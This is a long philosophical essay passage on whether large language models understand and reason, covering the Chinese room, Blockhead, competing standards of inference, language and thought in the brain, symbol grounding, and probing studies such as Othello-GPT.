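In John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for handling the symbols to produce answers that a native speaker might have written. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, which might understand Chinese as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

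An inferentialist would ask whether the rules for handling the symbols for "twelve tonnes" and "ten-tonne limit" respect which conclusions follow from which premises. If they do, the system may have what the theory requires for understanding, and the man's ignorance is no more relevant than the ignorance of a single brain cell. Searle would say that this is still only symbol handling. His argument applies equally to every program, so it gives no reason to credit one program with more understanding than another.

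Ned Block's example, now called Blockhead, does distinguish between programs. Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies include all the right inferences about bridges, but it draws none of them, because whoever filled the database did the reasoning. If understanding were just a pattern of correct answers, Blockhead would understand as well as anyone. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and most inferentialists have reason to agree. Piantadosi and Hill can easily exclude the machine, because its stored lines lack the internal relations they identify with meaning.

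A language model is not a Blockhead, a machine that looks up every reply in a stored list. If each point in a text had only ten sensible next tokens, a text of 100 tokens would have 10¹⁰⁰ sensible versions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. No model could store a reply to each version, even with a trillion (10¹²) weights. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word, but have limited capacity to do so and demonstrably write text that is absent from their training data. So a model has to work out many of its answers from something smaller than a list of answers. It might do so by blending stored examples that resemble the new case, a possibility that altered-task experiments try to test.

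### How much does reasoning require?

Whether this working out counts as reasoning depends on the standard, and philosophers' standards differ widely. The strictest, mentioned earlier, is Paul Boghossian's "taking condition", which requires a thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she sees a wet pavement and concludes that it has rained, she must treat the first thought as a reason for the second, rather than the first merely causing the second, and others can criticise her if the reason is bad. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) notes that Boghossian denies that this requires thoughts about one's own thoughts. But it does require beliefs, so if models have none, they don't reason by this standard.

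Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum give a less demanding account. In what they call a bare inferential transition, a system moves from one representation to another because of a built-in rule, and nothing else intervenes. The representations must have parts arranged somewhat like the words in a sentence, and the rule must apply because of that arrangement. For example, a rule might lead from "x is F" and "if x is F, then x is G" to "x is G", whether x is a chair or a lorry. A system can have such a rule and still break it often, since the rule describes what the system would do without performance errors.

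The evidence on this standard is divided. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, don't keep track of variables as a symbolic program would and have a limited ability to recombine familiar parts. But Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained to trace variables through simple programs (if a = b and b = 7, what is a?). It began with shallow shortcuts and later developed a general mechanism that worked for any variables and values. Millière and Buckner leave open whether the network's internal states have the sentence-like form that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require.

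Nicholas Shea's distinction, which doesn't depend on that form, is between habits that work only for particular content, like the "Curiosity killed the" example, and procedures that work for any content. The network that traces variables clearly has a procedure of the second kind. Models trained on ordinary text are a harder case. Millière and Buckner report evidence that such a model can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that its stored knowledge can override the mechanism when a valid conclusion is hard to believe. So a model may be able to reason by Shea's standard and still answer from stored knowledge.

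Cameron Buckner sets the lowest standard for reasoning because he wants to include animals. In his example, lions that would normally avoid a giraffe's kick have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. They judge a new scene by its similarity to earlier ones, and Buckner counts this flexible, context-sensitive categorising as inference. A model that only activated memorised pairs of inputs and outputs would not meet this standard. But the mechanism that GPT-2 small uses to compare years, described earlier, seems to meet it, which would mean that even an early model with only pre-training could reason about a few things.

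Replacing Boghossian's standard with Buckner's therefore changes the answer from "probably not" to "probably, at least sometimes", even though the facts about models stay the same. Shea's standard seems the most relevant to the plum question, because the comparison has to work for other weights and other limits. Brandom's standard is stricter than Shea's and closer to Boghossian's, because it requires speakers to be able to treat one claim as a reason for another.

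### Could models think without reasoning?

In *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024), Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that models don't think at all:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

They call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the premises entail or confirm the conclusion. They support the first premise of their argument by saying that if none of a supposed thinker's beliefs ever supported its conclusions, it would be better to assume that it wasn't thinking. The second premise rests on the idea that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would be about patterns of words. The model would then constantly make the mistake of drawing conclusions about the city of Paris from facts about how people use the word "Paris".

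The second premise is open to doubt even if a model's beliefs are all about words. Stoljar and Zhang concede that the model's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct. They think this would do little to reassure anyone who hopes that models think about the world, but by their own definition such a model would be rational.

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They argue that a system is irrational only if it makes incorrect inferences, and that making even incorrect inferences is a way of thinking, so an irrational model would still think. They compare this to a teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework and doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. The comparison works for a single mistake, but Stoljar and Zhang had in mind a system that gets nothing right, and one could reasonably doubt that such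 a system makes inferences at all. Whether it does depends on what inference is. If inference is a kind of process, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum believe, a system could follow a bad built-in rule every time and still be making inferences. But if Davidson was right that we should attribute beliefs only where they make a system look reasonably sensible, that supports Stoljar and Zhang.

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if models have minds, those minds probably work only by association, as when "Paris" brings "France" to mind, rather than by reasoning. To tell the two apart, they look at what can change the transition from one thought to another. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that poison was to blame. Reasons don't remove the association, but repeatedly smelling the dish without getting sick (extinction)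 can, as can pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning).

They apply this test to four ways of changing what a model does:

- Further pre-training resembles extinction. A model that has learned to continue "sleep" with "furiously" will gradually stop if it reads enough text in which the words don't occur together.
- Fine-tuning on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, since low scores discourage a response such as "That's a stupid question".
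- Changing the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random, doesn't act on any particular transition. They compare it to attaching electrodes to a brain.
- Chatting looks most like giving reasons, because a user can say that Baltimore is not in Texas and get a different answer. But chatting leaves the weights unchanged. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, so the message cannot become a belief, and without a belief the model cannot be acting for that reason.

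The fourth step is the weakest. Gottlieb and colleagues count both standing beliefs and passing judgements as thoughts, and a passing judgement might exist only in the network's activity while it processes the prompt. When a model accepts that "plum" means bridge and stops calling plums edible, its answer changes in the way the definition supports without any change to its weights. They admit that this kind of learning doesn't look very associative. They also discuss whether a model's attention mechanism could respond to reasons, but conclude that answering this requires first knowing whether the model makes inferences, which leaves the question open.

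Their test also conflates how a system acquired a transition with what the transition is. Researchers trained the variable-tracing network in the usual way, by adjusting its weights after each error, so by this test its transitions probably count as associative. Yet the network learned a general procedure. Similarly, children learn long division partly through correction and praise, but that doesn't mean they divide by association.

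For Brandom, associative thought would not be enough for understanding, because the parrot already associates "red" with red things. Association also leaves out how ideas fit together. As Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge, associating "lawyer" with "unscrupulous" is different from judging that lawyers are unscrupulous. Likewise, "lorry", "twelve", "limit" and "bridge" call up much the same ideas whether the limit is ten tonnes or fifteen, but the answer to the plum question changes. A system that understands the question has to be sensitive to that difference.

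Buckner would object that association can become flexible enough to do this, and that there is no sharp boundary between it and inference. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that people's reasoning also depends heavily on content, and that many of the failures cited against models have close parallels in human behaviour. These are good reasons not to demand that a model reason perfectly and independently of content. But it would still need more than simple links between pairs of ideas. If a richer kind of association reliably gives different answers for ten and fifteen tonnes, and does so for new cases, it already does much of what inferentialists wanted reasoning to do.

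### Models that define a concept and misapply it

If understanding a word means being able to use it in inferences, reciting its definition is not enough. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can define a concept correctly but fail to use it. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

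Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why exams work for people. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every relevant example into valid and invalid, and let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if f* is the only interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S. Someone who passes such a test has understood the concept, because no human misunderstanding would get every question right. The same conclusion follows for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If a model passes the keystone questions but still has the wrong interpretation, they call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

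One study tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means guessing, which would get half the questions wrong, so the models got about 28% wrong.

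In a separate test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in 2%. But a model can evidently be consistent and still misapply a concept, since DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning model.

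The blog post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* criticises the study for having no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may be weak evidence of understanding even in people. The post still says that people would probably fail less often than the models did. Some of the literary tasks also depend on rhymes and syllables, which are hard to detect from tokens, but the models failed in all three fields. The result is decent evidence that these models could define concepts better than they could use them. It doesn't show that they understood nothing, since they still classified most examples correctly.

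The seven models in the study are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. Related work suggests the problem hasn't disappeared. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character in a story knows with questions that require applying that knowledge, such as what the character will do. On one benchmark, models scored between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions. Help in the prompt or further training recovered part of the loss, so at least some of the failures did not come from a missing ability.

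*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and on falsified versions that lacked a phrase or had key words replaced. The models were much better at spotting the falsified definitions than at recognising the correct ones, the reverse of what the researchers expected. Most of the models tended to find or invent faults in correct definitions. Some of this may be pedantry, because definitions in a technical standard are often terse enough for a careful reader to want more.

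## Do people need reasoning to understand language?

People rarely feel that they are reasoning when they listen to each other, although one might expect them to reason every time if understanding a word is the ability to reason with it. Pettit (2010) observes in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension* that a person who overhears a stranger's phone call in her own language can't simply block out what the stranger is saying. If she doesn't know the language, she may not even hear where one word ends and the next begins.

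### Hearing what someone says, or working it out

John McDowell, Elizabeth Fricker and Berit Brogaard have defended versions of the perceptual view, on which fluent listeners hear what a speaker says much as they see that there is a desk in front of them. On the inferential view, listeners hear the words and work out what the speaker said, using their knowledge of the language and the situation. Grice's successors, notably Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, treat an utterance as evidence from which the listener infers what the speaker intends.

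Pettit notes that both sides accept that comprehension involves complicated processing, most of it unconscious. He thinks they disagree about what justifies a belief about what somebody said. A listener who infers what was said needs good grounds for taking the words to mean what she thinks they mean, while a listener who perceives it doesn't. Fricker, who favours the perceptual view, holds that the listener's belief is justified if the speaker seems to her to have said it and nothing counts against this. Pettit favours the perceptual view too, but objects that people say "it seemed to me that he said so" to excuse a mistake, not to defend a belief.

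Which view looks better depends on the sentence. *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* describes Ruth Millikan's view that hearing someone at a window say "It's raining" is another way of perceiving the rain, through English instead of through the sound on the roof. A thought experiment of Pettit's, which Brogaard (2024) retells in *The rational roles of experiences of utterance meanings*, also favours the perceptual view for simple cases. In it, neuroscientists falsely convince you that they have scrambled your understanding of words like "juice" and "mud". When Lucy asks for a glass of juice, you believe she must want something else, but it still seems to you that she is asking for juice, just as an optical illusion persists after you learn that it is one. Pettit concludes that you understand the word without even believing that it means juice.

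The sentence "The burglar threatened the student with a knife" is harder for the perceptual view to explain. Gasparri and Murez (2019), in *Hearing Meanings*, point out that the grammar allows either person to have the knife. Readers assume the burglar has it because they know that burglars are more likely to carry one. Brogaard (2016), in *In defense of hearing meanings*, responds to such examples by arguing that background knowledge can shape what a listener hears without the listener inferring anything from it. Context does affect hearing in this way when, for instance, it helps people make out a muffled "deaf" at the end of "Lois had to read lips because she was deaf."

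Gasparri and Murez propose testing whether new evidence changes the interpretation in a rational way, much as Gottlieb and colleagues tested language models. Someone who learned that students here carry knives and burglars don't might well read the sentence differently, which suggests inference. Brogaard counts a process as inference only if the person could become aware of it. Gasparri and Murez reject this condition because people seem to draw some conclusions unconsciously, for example when they adjust their beliefs to reduce a conflict between them. If reasoning means moving from some contents to others that the first ones support, it doesn't require awareness, and deciding who has the knife looks like reasoning.

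By the same test, hearing "juice" as juice looks like perception, because contrary evidence doesn't change how the word seems. So comprehension probably involves both perception and inference. Gasparri and Murez would give inference a larger role. They argue that even "The book weighs 15.5 ounces" requires it, since the listener has to take "book" to mean a physical object and not a text. This example is less convincing, because a learned habit of connecting "weighs" with objects might be enough to settle the meaning.

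The inferential view is most convincing for indirect requests. A guest says "It's cold in here", and the host closes the window. The guest hasn't mentioned the window, so the host has to work out why she made the remark and what she wants him to do. Brogaard gives a similar example, "There is a bull behind the fence", which may be a warning although neither the words nor the grammar mark it as one. But people have presumably stopped working out the request in a stock phrase such as "Can you pass the salt?" and simply recognise it.

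### What brain scans and aphasia show

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of evidence on whether the brain areas that process language also do the reasoning. Researchers locate a person's language network by comparing brain activity during language processing with activity during a similar task that doesn't involve language, then check whether the same areas respond to other tasks. The network lies mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes and responds to speech, writing and signing. It responds little, if at all, when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Those tasks activate other networks, which don't overlap with the language network.

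Scans show only which areas are active, so evidence from brain damage is also important. People with severe aphasia have lost most of their ability to produce and understand words and sentences, usually after a stroke. Some can still solve mathematical problems, plan, reason about causes and work out what another person thinks. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language, and some people with brain injuries struggle to reason but keep full command of language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

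Watumull replies in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts and serves primarily for communicating with oneself. This is hard to reconcile with the people who reason despite severe aphasia, at least if he means the kind of language they have lost.

But these patients show only that people can reason without language. There is less evidence that people can understand language without reasoning. People with Williams syndrome still reason, though less well than others. And when Fedorenko and colleagues call someone's language intact, they mainly mean that the person can process word meanings and build sentences. A person could do both and still not realise that a guest wants the window closed.

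The reasoning tasks in the scanner were also mostly deliberate, such as logic problems. Even if the language network is quiet while someone solves a logic problem, it could still make quick inferences when they read about the burglar, or other brain areas could make them. The findings also don't rule out that language helps reasoning to develop. Deaf children who grow up with little or no access to language can learn mathematics and reason about causes, but some aspects of their reasoning are delayed.

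### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, apply this separation to AI by distinguishing formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", and that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world. It draws on abilities that aren't specific to language, of which they discuss four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social reasoning. They warn against assuming that a fluent system must be good at thinking, and against dismissing a system as a model of language because it thinks badly.

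Both sides of this distinction involve meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal because the language network responds to them. They count general knowledge about things as functional. People with semantic dementia, for example, can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange.

Drawing a boundary between formal and functional competence raises Quine's problem of separating truths of meaning from truths of fact. It also separates some abilities that inferentialists would keep together. For example, models could recognise the correct form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they had trouble inferring that the semantics was too. Mahowald and colleagues see this as an illustration of the gap between the two competences. An inferentialist would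 say that a model that can't make this inference hasn't fully understood the construction.

In the April 2024 version of their paper, they judged that models had nearly human-level formal competence in English but uneven functional competence. GPT-3 had trouble with three-digit addition, and GPT-4 with larger numbers. Models that seemed to pass tests about characters' false beliefs scored below chance when researchers added simple controls, such as telling the character where the hidden object really was.

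The verdict on mathematics is now out of date, since current models prove new theorems. The doubts about social reasoning have held up better, because models in the 2026 comparison described earlier still had trouble applying what a character knows. Mahowald and colleagues also expected that next-word prediction alone would not produce functional competence. Developers have relied on further training and external tools, but this doesn't show that prediction alone could not have been enough.

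### Shallow and deep understanding

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, propose that the brain's language system provides only shallow understanding. It works out what a sentence says from knowledge of how people use words, without checking this against knowledge of the world. They point out that the language system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog. For deep understanding, it has to pass information to other systems, a process they call exportation. Those systems might build a mental model of people, objects or places, call up memories, or produce an image.

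Their clearest example is thinking about other minds. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responds when people read about what a character believes, even if nobody asks them about it. It also responds to silent films that require thinking about mental states, so it isn't specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues report that the wider network it belongs to responds more strongly to jokes, sarcasm and indirect speech than to literal language. This supports the inferential view in the cases where it was already most plausible, such as the guest's remark about the cold.

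The evidence for exportation to other systems is weaker. Areas involved in physical reasoning respond more when people solve verbal problems about objects than about social situations, and preliminary results point to exportation for descriptions of places. But some studies have found no exportation. Casto and colleagues add that activity in these systems may not be enough for deep understanding, because a distracted reader can try to picture a scene and fail. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour. Without one, nobody can check whether people understand less when the other systems are inactive.

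Even if the proposal is right, deep understanding may require more than reasoning, or something different from it. Picturing a face from a novelist's description, for example, doesn't seem to be an inference. People may also manage with shallow understanding much of the time, as when someone half-listens to their spouse complain about their day.

Casto and colleagues compare the language system on its own to early models such as GPT-2, but not to all models. They cite evidence that models trained only on text can develop separate specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking. A model might therefore have something like exportation without engineers adding separate parts for it.

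### Does language make reasoning possible?

So far the question has been whether understanding language depends on reasoning. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that there is also a dependence in the other direction, because the success of language models supports the idea that people think in natural language. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects, such as physics, numbers and people's motives.
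2. The best explanation is that language is compact and abstract, which makes this kind of reasoning computationally manageable.
3. So language may well play a similar role in human thought.

Rothschild uses "reasoning" to mean only producing sensible conclusions, whatever mental states a system has or lacks. He illustrates how compact language is by comparing the message "your bicycle has been stolen", which takes about 200 bits to store, with a 15-second video of the theft, which takes about 12 million. The video also shows details such as the thief's clothes and the colour of the bicycle, most of which are useless for working out what will happen next. A system that predicts text has far fewer possibilities to consider than one that predicts video.

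Rothschild says that a video-prediction system with no language training would refute the claim about AI systems if its predictions showed strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers. A system that learned new video games as quickly as people do would also refute it. In a note from May 2026, he says that later developments would not significantly change his argument and that reasoning models support it.

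The most serious objection is that the people who wrote a model's training text had already divided the world into objects, agents and causes, and had reasoned a great deal about them. Models may therefore reason well because of what the text contains, not because language is a good medium to think in. Rothschild accepts that models receive these abstractions ready-made, whereas people learn many of them without language. He also accepts that, for a model, learning a language can't be separated from learning a huge amount about the world. Separating the two explanations would require training data that was just as rich in human conclusions but didn't express them in language, and it is hard to see what that could be.

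The evidence from aphasia limits the argument further, because adults who still reason after losing language can't be reasoning in it. This is compatible with Rothschild's conclusion, which is that language makes some inferences easier, not that thinking is impossible without it. His argument is more convincing about how people acquire certain abilities. For example, children seem to need a system of counting symbols to grasp exact numbers above three. Fedorenko and colleagues would point out that these symbols need not be words, since "9" works as well as "nine". But even if children need the words at first, they could later lose them to aphasia and still be able to count.

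## How much meaning does pre-training supply?

People learn many of their first words alongside the things those words stand for, while a model trained only on text gets only the words. If meaning depends on a connection to those things, more text won't supply it. But if meaning depends largely on how words and sentences relate to one another, pre-training could supply a great deal of it.

### Arguments that text is not enough

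Millière and Buckner trace the worry to Stevan Harnad, who argued in 1990 that nobody could learn what words mean just by consulting a dictionary. For someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, each definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols, never to a dog or a river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and held that symbols need a connection to the world through the senses.

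Bender and Koller (2020) applied the worry to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it can't connect its words to the world.

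This has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, presumably because people have written so much about both, whereas the octopus had read only two people's messages. Bender and Koller could still say that useful advice doesn't show a grasp of meaning, but they would need an argument that doesn't rely on the octopus failing.

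Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, offers one. It aims to show that an "ambiguity barrier" separates models from meaning however fluent they become:

1. A language pairs a set of concepts with an equally large set of words, and understanding a word means getting from the word to its concept.
2. In pre-training, a model receives the words and learns only the probability of each word in each context, P(word | context).
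3. Two communities could live in such different worlds that they had no concepts in common.
4. They could still have the same number of concepts, and their words could follow one another with the same probabilities.
5. The choice of words is arbitrary, so the two communities could even use the same ones.
6. A model trained on either community's text would then learn the same thing, and nothing it had learned would settle which community's concepts its words express.

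Nissani concludes that the words a model learns are detached from their meanings. The argument resembles the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye make with their imaginary language English*, but Nissani explains more fully what the two languages would have to share.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Nissani argues from the truism that whatever exists is possible, so if one community has these probabilities, another could have them too. But this doesn't show that the same probabilities could occur with completely different concepts. On Nissani's own account, the probabilities result from the concepts and the relations between them. English text contains sums, timetables and weight limits, so the other community's word "twelve" would have to come after "eleven", equal twice "six" and exceed "ten". It is hard to see what such a word could mean except twelve. The same goes for "and" and "not". If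 so, two communities whose words had the same probabilities would share at least some concepts.

Other words leave more room for ambiguity. Something in the second world might be described the way bridges are in ours, but it would have to carry traffic over rivers and sometimes collapse under too much weight, so it would be rather like a bridge. People who saw all the colours differently from us might write about red exactly as we do.

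Nissani also ignores synonyms and words with several meanings, and would be surprised if such details were essential to understanding. But they are a problem for the argument even if they aren't essential, because each is another pattern that the second language would have to match. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a model's words have no meaning, because on the externalist view discussed earlier, a model could borrow reference from the community that actually wrote its training text. Still, the argument suggests that if two worlds had the same structure, a model couldn't determine from their texts alone which one it was reading about.

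### Could something think without senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the grounding argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them. Chalmers rejects the claim that genuine thought requires senses by imagining a "pure thinker", which can think but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes.

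Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't. One possible reason is that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience. In people, the evidence supports this for some concepts, such as "red", but much less for abstract ones such as "two". An opponent could reply that things people found conceivable have often turned out to be impossible. Still, anyone who says that all thought needs senses has to explain what senses contribute to arithmetic.

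A closer comparison for a language model is a pure thinker that can also read and write. It could come to think about Barack Obama by reading about him, as people do with politicians they know only from reading. But it couldn't fully grasp "red". Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has learned about colour in a black-and-white room. It would also have trouble with words like "this" and "that". Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, notes that a system without perception doesn't know what "this chair" refers to. Chalmers agrees that the thinker couldn't use perception to pick out what such words refer to, but thinks it could take over the reference of "that person" from someone else's sentence.

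How much a model loses by learning only from text is partly an empirical question, and on tasks set in words it seems to lose surprisingly little. Chalmers cites studies in which text-only models arranged colours and spatial directions internally in almost the same way as models that had also trained on images. GPT-4 scored about the same on standardised exams with and without training on images. These results don't bear on what it is like to see red. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses is a poor reason to deny that models think, but he doesn't claim that they do.

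### How to look for meaning inside a network

Nobody builds a set of concepts into current models, and Nissani says that they evidently lack one. But training might produce one, and researchers can look for it. Millière and Buckner describe what researchers would have to show, using the example of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

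Researchers first test whether the model's activations (the numbers passing through a given layer) carry the information. They run the model on many sentences, record the activations, and label each sentence singular or plural. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a list of weights w and a number b, and predicts "plural" whenever w · x + b is greater than zero, where x is the list of activations. If the probe also predicts the labels of new sentences accurately, the activations carry the information.

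But a network can carry information that it never uses, so the second step is to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects.

Even this doesn't show that the activations represent number, because a representation can be wrong. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the cell stands for whatever sets it off, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To say that it stands for flies, and is wrong when it responds to a bee, we need a theory of what the cell is for. Many philosophers appeal to its history: evolution kept the cell because it helped frogs catch flies. Training similarly keeps the internal states that help a model perform well.

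Researchers can use such a theory to test for mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe decodes "plural" from its activations. If shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject as plural.

Philosophers disagree about what pre-training selects for. Some think it selects only for predicting text, so a model's internal states have the function of tracking words and not the world. Millière and Buckner report an argument that post-training changes this, because human raters reward factual accuracy. If so, pre-training alone might leave a model without any representation of, say, bridges, even if the model stored everything people have written about them. Schüle doubts that post-training makes so much difference, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities with words without it. The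 distinction between tracking words and tracking the world also seems too sharp, because a model has to get the geography right to predict an accurate atlas well, although training on a flat-earth forum would reward it for getting the geography wrong.

### A model that plays Othello

The best-known example of this method is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on the moves played since it was placed. The model was never given the board or the rules, but its moves were nearly always legal, even after an opening move that the researchers had left out of the training games.

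*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers then looked for the board inside the network. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did badly. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe can do part of the reconstruction itself, just as a person could work out the board from the list of moves. A second team looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, and with these labels linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly. When researchers altered the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

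The model therefore contains this information and uses it. Later work gave a more complicated account of how the model works out the board. Millière and Buckner report that the model seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate local rules that sometimes conflict. One rule, for example, updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. The model also seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, when simpler shortcuts may be enough.

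The interventions still show that the model keeps track of the board and that its moves depend on it. But it probably hasn't learned the general rule that trapped discs change colour. A person who knows that rule could apply it on a larger board, where rules about A4 and its neighbours wouldn't help. There is also no evidence that the model plans by playing out future moves internally.

Nissani's ambiguity also remains. The network would have been the same if its training lists had recorded a game with lamps that switch on and off by the same rules. Probes and interventions can show that a network has captured a structure, but they can't distinguish between two worlds that share it. An inferentialist may think nothing is missing, but someone who thinks meaning requires reference would also have to point out that the lists came from games of Othello.

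### Changing what the commands mean

Probing always raises the question of whether the model or the probe did the learning. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested this with a model they trained from scratch on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. The training text introduced each program with five grids, each shown before and after the program ran but never in between.

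For the first half of training, the model produced repetitive programs, and only about 10% of them did what the grids required. It then began to write more varied programs, but the share that were correct didn't rise from 25% to over 90% until the last quarter. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations after each command it wrote to predict where the robot would be, which way it would be facing and whether there would be an obstacle in front of it. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

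Perhaps, though, the activations contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probes learned to work out the robot's position from the list. To check, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In the other, all five commands got new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would now be after each command, and trained new probes to read this from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to read as the old ones. They were harder, as the accuracies in per cent show:

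| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The result supports the claim that the model had learned something about what the commands do, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The most powerful probe lost only 6.2 points even when every command had a new meaning, so it could evidently learn a good deal on its own. The larger drops may also have another cause. Only two of the original commands turn the robot, but four of the five do in the last version, which could make the robot's direction harder to track regardless of what the activations contain. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the drop is then between 1.7 and 5.9 points. We would expect a small drop in that case because the robot's new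 path is roughly a mirror image of the old one. Jin and Rinard also didn't alter the activations to see whether the programs changed, so they have better evidence that the information is present than that the model uses it.

Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn meaning from programs paired with tests if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard did not equip their model this way, but its training text included a complete description of the robot's world before and after every program, which ordinary text rarely provides.

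### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz see understanding as grasping connections, and they sort findings like these into three tiers by the kind of connection involved.

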